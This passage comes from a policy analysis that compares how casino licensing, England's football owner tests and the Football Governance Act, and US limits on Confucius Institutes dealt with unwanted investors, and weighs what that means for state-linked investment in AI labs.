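MGX's stake was probably below 5% when Anthropic listed, so the automatic rules would not have applied to it either. The Commission could still have called MGX in, because it can call in any voting shareholder. For AI labs this discretionary power would matter more than the thresholds, but officials could abuse it, as they could any fitness test.

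Casino companies such as MGM Resorts and Las Vegas Sands have still raised billions of dollars under these rules. Licensing does make lending to a casino riskier, because a lender without a licence can't take over the gambling business of a borrower that defaults. The lender's only quick alternative is to stop the gambling, which makes the property worth much less. TAG Alliances notes that borrowers can use this to renegotiate their loans.

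### How English football clubs found rich owners

Football clubs compete for players by offering higher wages, so a club with a very rich owner makes players more expensive for all the others. Abu Dhabi's ruling family bought Manchester City in 2008, and Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund led the purchase of Newcastle United in 2021, according to Sportstar's *UK government to tighten regulation of football team owners*. Manchester City became one of the strongest clubs in Europe.

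The Independent's *New football regulator could help foreign state ownership of Premier League clubs* (2024) reports that some Premier League clubs lobbied for a ban on state ownership. They may have been caught in a race to the bottom, or they may have wanted weaker rivals. Human rights campaigners supported limits because they objected to governments using clubs for political ends.

For many years the football authorities ran the only general test of club owners. It was mainly a list of facts that disqualify a person, such as certain convictions or bankruptcies. The *Owners’ and Directors’ Test* used by the FA, English football's governing body, includes a long list of insolvency procedures. The leagues sometimes enforced their tests. In March 2022 the EFL, which runs the three divisions below the Premier League, charged four people and Rochdale's club with breaches, according to its *Decision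 of the Disciplinary Commission with Reasons* (2022).

Critics thought the tests for football club owners were too weak because they could exclude a convicted fraudster but did little to stop an owner from running a club into debt. Mondaq's *Football Club Owners Take Heed* names Bury, Macclesfield Town, Derby County and Reading among the clubs that collapsed or came close. In its white paper on football, the UK government complained that some owners had forgotten they were only custodians of their clubs. The Premier League's clubs also approve its rules, so competitors were regulating one another.

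The Newcastle purchase exposed another weakness, because the Premier League approved it after receiving legal assurances that the Saudi state would not control the club, although the crown prince chairs the fund that bought it. Roman Abramovich, the Russian billionaire who was the most prominent owner to leave under pressure, gave up Chelsea in 2022 because of British government sanctions, according to Sports Illustrated's *England’s Soccer Regulator Has a Serious Warning for Man City*. The league disqualified him as a director only after he had started to sell.

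### The Football Governance Act 2025

The Football Governance Act 2025 created the Independent Football Regulator. From the 2027/28 season, all 116 clubs in the top five men's divisions will need a licence from it, according to Mondaq's *The IFR Licensing Regime*. The regulator can already test existing owners if information gives it grounds for concern. Since 5 May 2026, nobody may become an owner without its approval.

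An owner is anyone who holds more than 25% of a club's shares or votes, can appoint or remove its directors or other officers, or otherwise has significant influence over it. Under this test, no state fund's stake in Anthropic or OpenAI would be large enough on its own to make the fund an owner. A regulator would have to prove influence, and the soft power that Dario Amodei described might be too vague to prove.

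Under the *Football Governance Act 2025*, the regulator must approve an individual who meets these conditions:

- The person is honest and financially sound.
- The person has enough money to support the club.
- The regulator has no grounds to suspect that any of the person's wealth is connected to serious crime.

The regulator has little room to reject an owner for any other reason. The Act lists what the regulator may consider, such as convictions, court cases and British sanctions, and requires it to ignore almost everything else. The regulator may add to the list, but section 37 forbids any rule that would let it decide a case solely on a person's connection with a government. David Kogan, who chairs the regulator, said it couldn't block a buyer "just because it's a Norwegian sovereign fund", according to The Straits Times' *Football regulator has ‘absolute power’ to force Man City owners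 to sell*.

Ministers deliberately chose not to restrict state ownership of football clubs. Lucy Frazer, the minister responsible in early 2024, said the government cared whether clubs were financially sustainable, not who owned them. Her bill would also have made the regulator consider British foreign and trade policy, which the campaign group FairSquare feared would help friendly autocracies buy clubs. City AM's *Government bows to Uefa pressure over Football Regulator foreign policy veto* (2024) reports that the next government dropped the clause after UEFA, European football's governing body, warned that political interference could make England lose its place in Euro 2028, which it is co-hosting. Around the same time as Frazer's bill, her government introduced a ban on full foreign state ownership of news organisations, so ministers were willing to bar state owners where they thought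 the harm was serious enough.

The regulator's first decisions were routine approvals that did not test how it would treat a government. In September 2026 it cleared an investment in Northampton Town by a group that includes the former Brazilian international Alexandre Pato (Brown, 2026, *Northampton investment clears IFR hurdle as Sports Alpha deal nears completion*). In November it approved two American investors in Bolton Wanderers, Tim Leiweke and Francesca Bodie, whose firm had already put several million pounds into the club (Gallagher, 2026, *Regulator clears Leiweke and Bodie’s Bolton investment*).

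### Manchester City's disguised money

The Manchester City case is better evidence about a state-linked owner, although it concerns older league rules. The Premier League limits clubs' losses, and European football has similar rules, so owners can't pay for everything. In September 2026 the Premier League announced that an independent commission had found that the club broke these rules between 2009 and 2018, and that its owner, an Abu Dhabi company, had secretly paid most of the fees that sponsors appeared to pay.

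The commission put the sponsors' own payments at about £119 million and the owner's disguised payments at about £831 million, according to Goal's *Mancini payments take centre stage* (2026). The owner therefore supplied most of the total:

£831 million ÷ (£831 million + £119 million) = 87%

The club has appealed. It says that its owner did not fund the sponsorships and that some of the money came from the Abu Dhabi government, which wanted to promote tourism. The commission accepted that the first deals with two Emirati companies, the airline Etihad and the telecoms company Etisalat, were genuine.

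If the ruling stands, it is a warning for anyone drafting a floor for AI labs, because a state that can't buy shares in a lab could instead have a state company overpay for the lab's services or buy more than it needs. OpenAI already sells to Abu Dhabi's state oil company and to Mubadala, and no evidence suggests that those contracts are shams. But regulators would have trouble telling a sham contract from a real one, because nobody knows the fair price of a new AI service. Enforcement can also be slow, as the Premier League began its investigation in December 2018 and was still waiting for a decision on the penalty almost eight years later.

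The case also shows how a state investor might put pressure on a regulator. Bloomberg reported that Emirati officials privately warned Britain that a bad outcome could damage relations, though Brown (2026) treats this as unconfirmed in *Manchester City case tests football regulation against diplomatic pressure*. The UAE invested more than £30 billion in Britain over five years, and later reports suggested that it might withhold money from a planned technology corridor between Oxford and Cambridge. Sports Mole's *Man City guilty verdict sparks UAE investment warning over UK economy* notes that Manchester City's chairman, Khaldoon Al Mubarak, also runs Mubadala, one of MGX's founding partners. Lawyers and academics quoted in that article doubted that losing some Emirati investment would harm the wider economy.

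The prime minister, Andy Burnham, said it would be wrong for him to intervene, according to Al-Monitor's *Spotlight on UK-UAE ties amid Manchester City scandal* (2026). The regulator can order an owner to sell. Kogan told MPs that it had the "stomach" to act against the club's owner if the evidence justified it, but it will wait for the appeal.

The Act hasn't removed state money from English football, because it wasn't meant to. Mondaq's *The UK Football Governance Act 2025* reports rising club valuations and continued interest from state-backed buyers. Clifford Chance's *The New Independent Regulator for English men's Football* (2026) predicts that the rules will reduce investors' risk of losses but limit speculative gains. It is too early to know whether owners will behave better, since the regulator began vetting new ones only in May 2026.

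### Confucius Institutes at American universities

Confucius Institutes teach Chinese language and culture at foreign universities, with money and staff from bodies tied to the Chinese government. The first in the United States opened in 2004. Critics feared that the institutes would spread propaganda or discourage universities from discussing subjects such as Tibet and Taiwan, and some officials suspected them of spying.

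Congress restricted defence funding for universities that hosted Confucius Institutes, but did not ban the institutes. In 2018 it stopped the Defense Department from paying for Chinese language programmes at these universities unless they got a waiver. A second law, for the 2021 fiscal year, extended the limit to almost all defence funding from October 2023. Thirteen universities applied for a waiver under the first law, and none had received one by July 2023.

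GAO, the congressional auditor, counted 96 Confucius Institutes in the US in 2019, according to The Japan Times (2023). GAO's *With Nearly All U.S. Confucius Institutes Closed* (2023) found that fewer than five were open by July 2023. GAO also surveyed 88 universities that had closed their institutes, and 74 replied.

| Reason for closing | Universities that said it mattered to "a great extent" |
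|---|---|
| Possible loss of federal funding | 45 of 74 |
| Other financial concerns | 11 of 74 |
| Concern for the university's reputation | 10 of 74 |

Another 11 universities said federal funding mattered to "some extent". Pressure from politicians and officials also played a part for 44 of the 74. Some closures might have happened without the laws. In the year to early 2019, at least ten universities announced plans to close their institutes amid allegations of censorship, according to FIRE, a free speech group. But the first law was already in force for part of that year, so the law and the allegations overlapped.

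Of the 74 universities, 59 said they had not been concerned at all about the threats to national security that Congress feared, such as spying and theft of intellectual property. FBI officials told GAO that they did not have enough evidence of crime or malign influence to treat the institutes as a national security priority, but they still worried about soft power, such as pressure on a university not to offend its Chinese partners. Amodei expected similar influence from Gulf investors.

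### Ties that continued under other names

Many universities kept working with the same Chinese partners. In GAO's survey, 43 of the 74 still had a partnership with the Chinese university that had helped to run their institute:

43 ÷ 74 = 58%

Twenty universities said the relationship had weakened or gone dormant, often because of the Covid-19 pandemic. Nine said their former partner still supported their Chinese language courses, and eight said their partnership was older than the institute.

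The National Association of Scholars, a conservative group that campaigned against the institutes, describes these ties as a deliberate rebranding in its report *After Confucius Institutes*. It counted 104 institutes that had closed or were closing. At 58 of those universities, ties with the Chinese partner continued:

58 ÷ 104 = 56%

The critics' figure is almost the same as the government auditor's, which makes both more credible, but critics and universities disagree about what the ties mean. The association also found that 28 universities had replaced their institute with a similar programme, and that many institute staff had moved to these programmes. A university could comply with the law by closing the institute and changing the name. The Defense Department told GAO it was looking for programmes that met the legal definition of a Confucius Institute but used a different name.

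After losing the Chinese money, 41 universities in GAO's survey reported fewer Chinese cultural activities and 30 reported fewer resources for learning Chinese. Many used their own budgets instead, while 16 received support for Chinese courses from American government programmes and 12 received it from Taiwan. Fourteen said the closures had made little or no difference.

It is much harder to show that conduct improved, because there is little evidence that it was bad. Of the 74 universities, 72 said visiting Chinese staff had never had any power to make decisions on campus. Sixteen had been somewhat or slightly worried about academic freedom. Eleven still received foreign support for China-related programmes and said they applied some of the same safeguards to it. All 11 kept control of their courses, but only four published how much money they received.

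### Reports of foreign gifts

A weaker rule already covered much of this money. Since 1986, Section 117 of the Higher Education Act has required American universities to report gifts and contracts from a foreign source worth $250,000 or more in a year, but it doesn't forbid them. For decades the government hardly enforced the rule, and many universities ignored it.

In 2019 a Senate subcommittee found that nearly 70% of the universities that had received more than $250,000 from the Chinese body in charge of the Confucius Institutes had not properly reported it. The Education Department then began investigating individual universities. In 2020 it said that its investigations had led universities to report about $6.5 billion in previously unreported foreign money. The money came from many countries, including Qatar and Saudi Arabia, and most of it was legal.

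This is good evidence that enforcement changes what universities report, but it doesn't show that they turned money away afterwards. A university or an AI lab can't tell from disclosures whether others are refusing an investor unless the reports are reliable, and for more than thirty years the universities' reports weren't. The $250,000 threshold also left many Confucius Institutes out of the reports, since some universities received only $125,000 to $250,000 to support theirs.

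### How the rules compare

| | Did the unwanted money leave? | Did the industry still find capital? | Did conduct improve? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nevada casinos | Yes, over about thirty years, with help from prosecutors | Yes (strong evidence) | Probably, but several causes overlap |
| English football | State money remains legal | Yes, so far | Too early to tell |
| Confucius Institutes | Yes (strong evidence), though many partnerships survived | Only in part, and many programmes shrank | Little evidence either way |

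The Nevada case is the most encouraging for supporters of a floor, but the money that replaced the gangsters' came from investors the state had previously kept out. A floor on AI investors couldn't open up a similar new supply of capital, because frontier labs can already sell shares to almost anyone. Anthropic's listing opened up a new supply for one lab without any change in the law.

Congress got faster results from the universities because it controlled something they valued more than the Chinese money. Some told GAO that they had received $125,000 to $250,000 for their institute, compared with more than $400,000 from the Defense Department for language training:

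$400,000 ÷ $250,000 = 1.6

$400,000 ÷ $125,000 = 3.2

The defence money was therefore worth at least 1.6 to 3.2 times as much. A similar condition on federal contracts would put far less pressure on a large AI lab. Anthropic lost its Pentagon contract in 2026 and kept growing, while OpenAI was counting on several billion dollars from Emirati investors that autumn. A government that wanted labs to refuse such investors would have to threaten to take away something worth more to them than the investment, or ban the investment.
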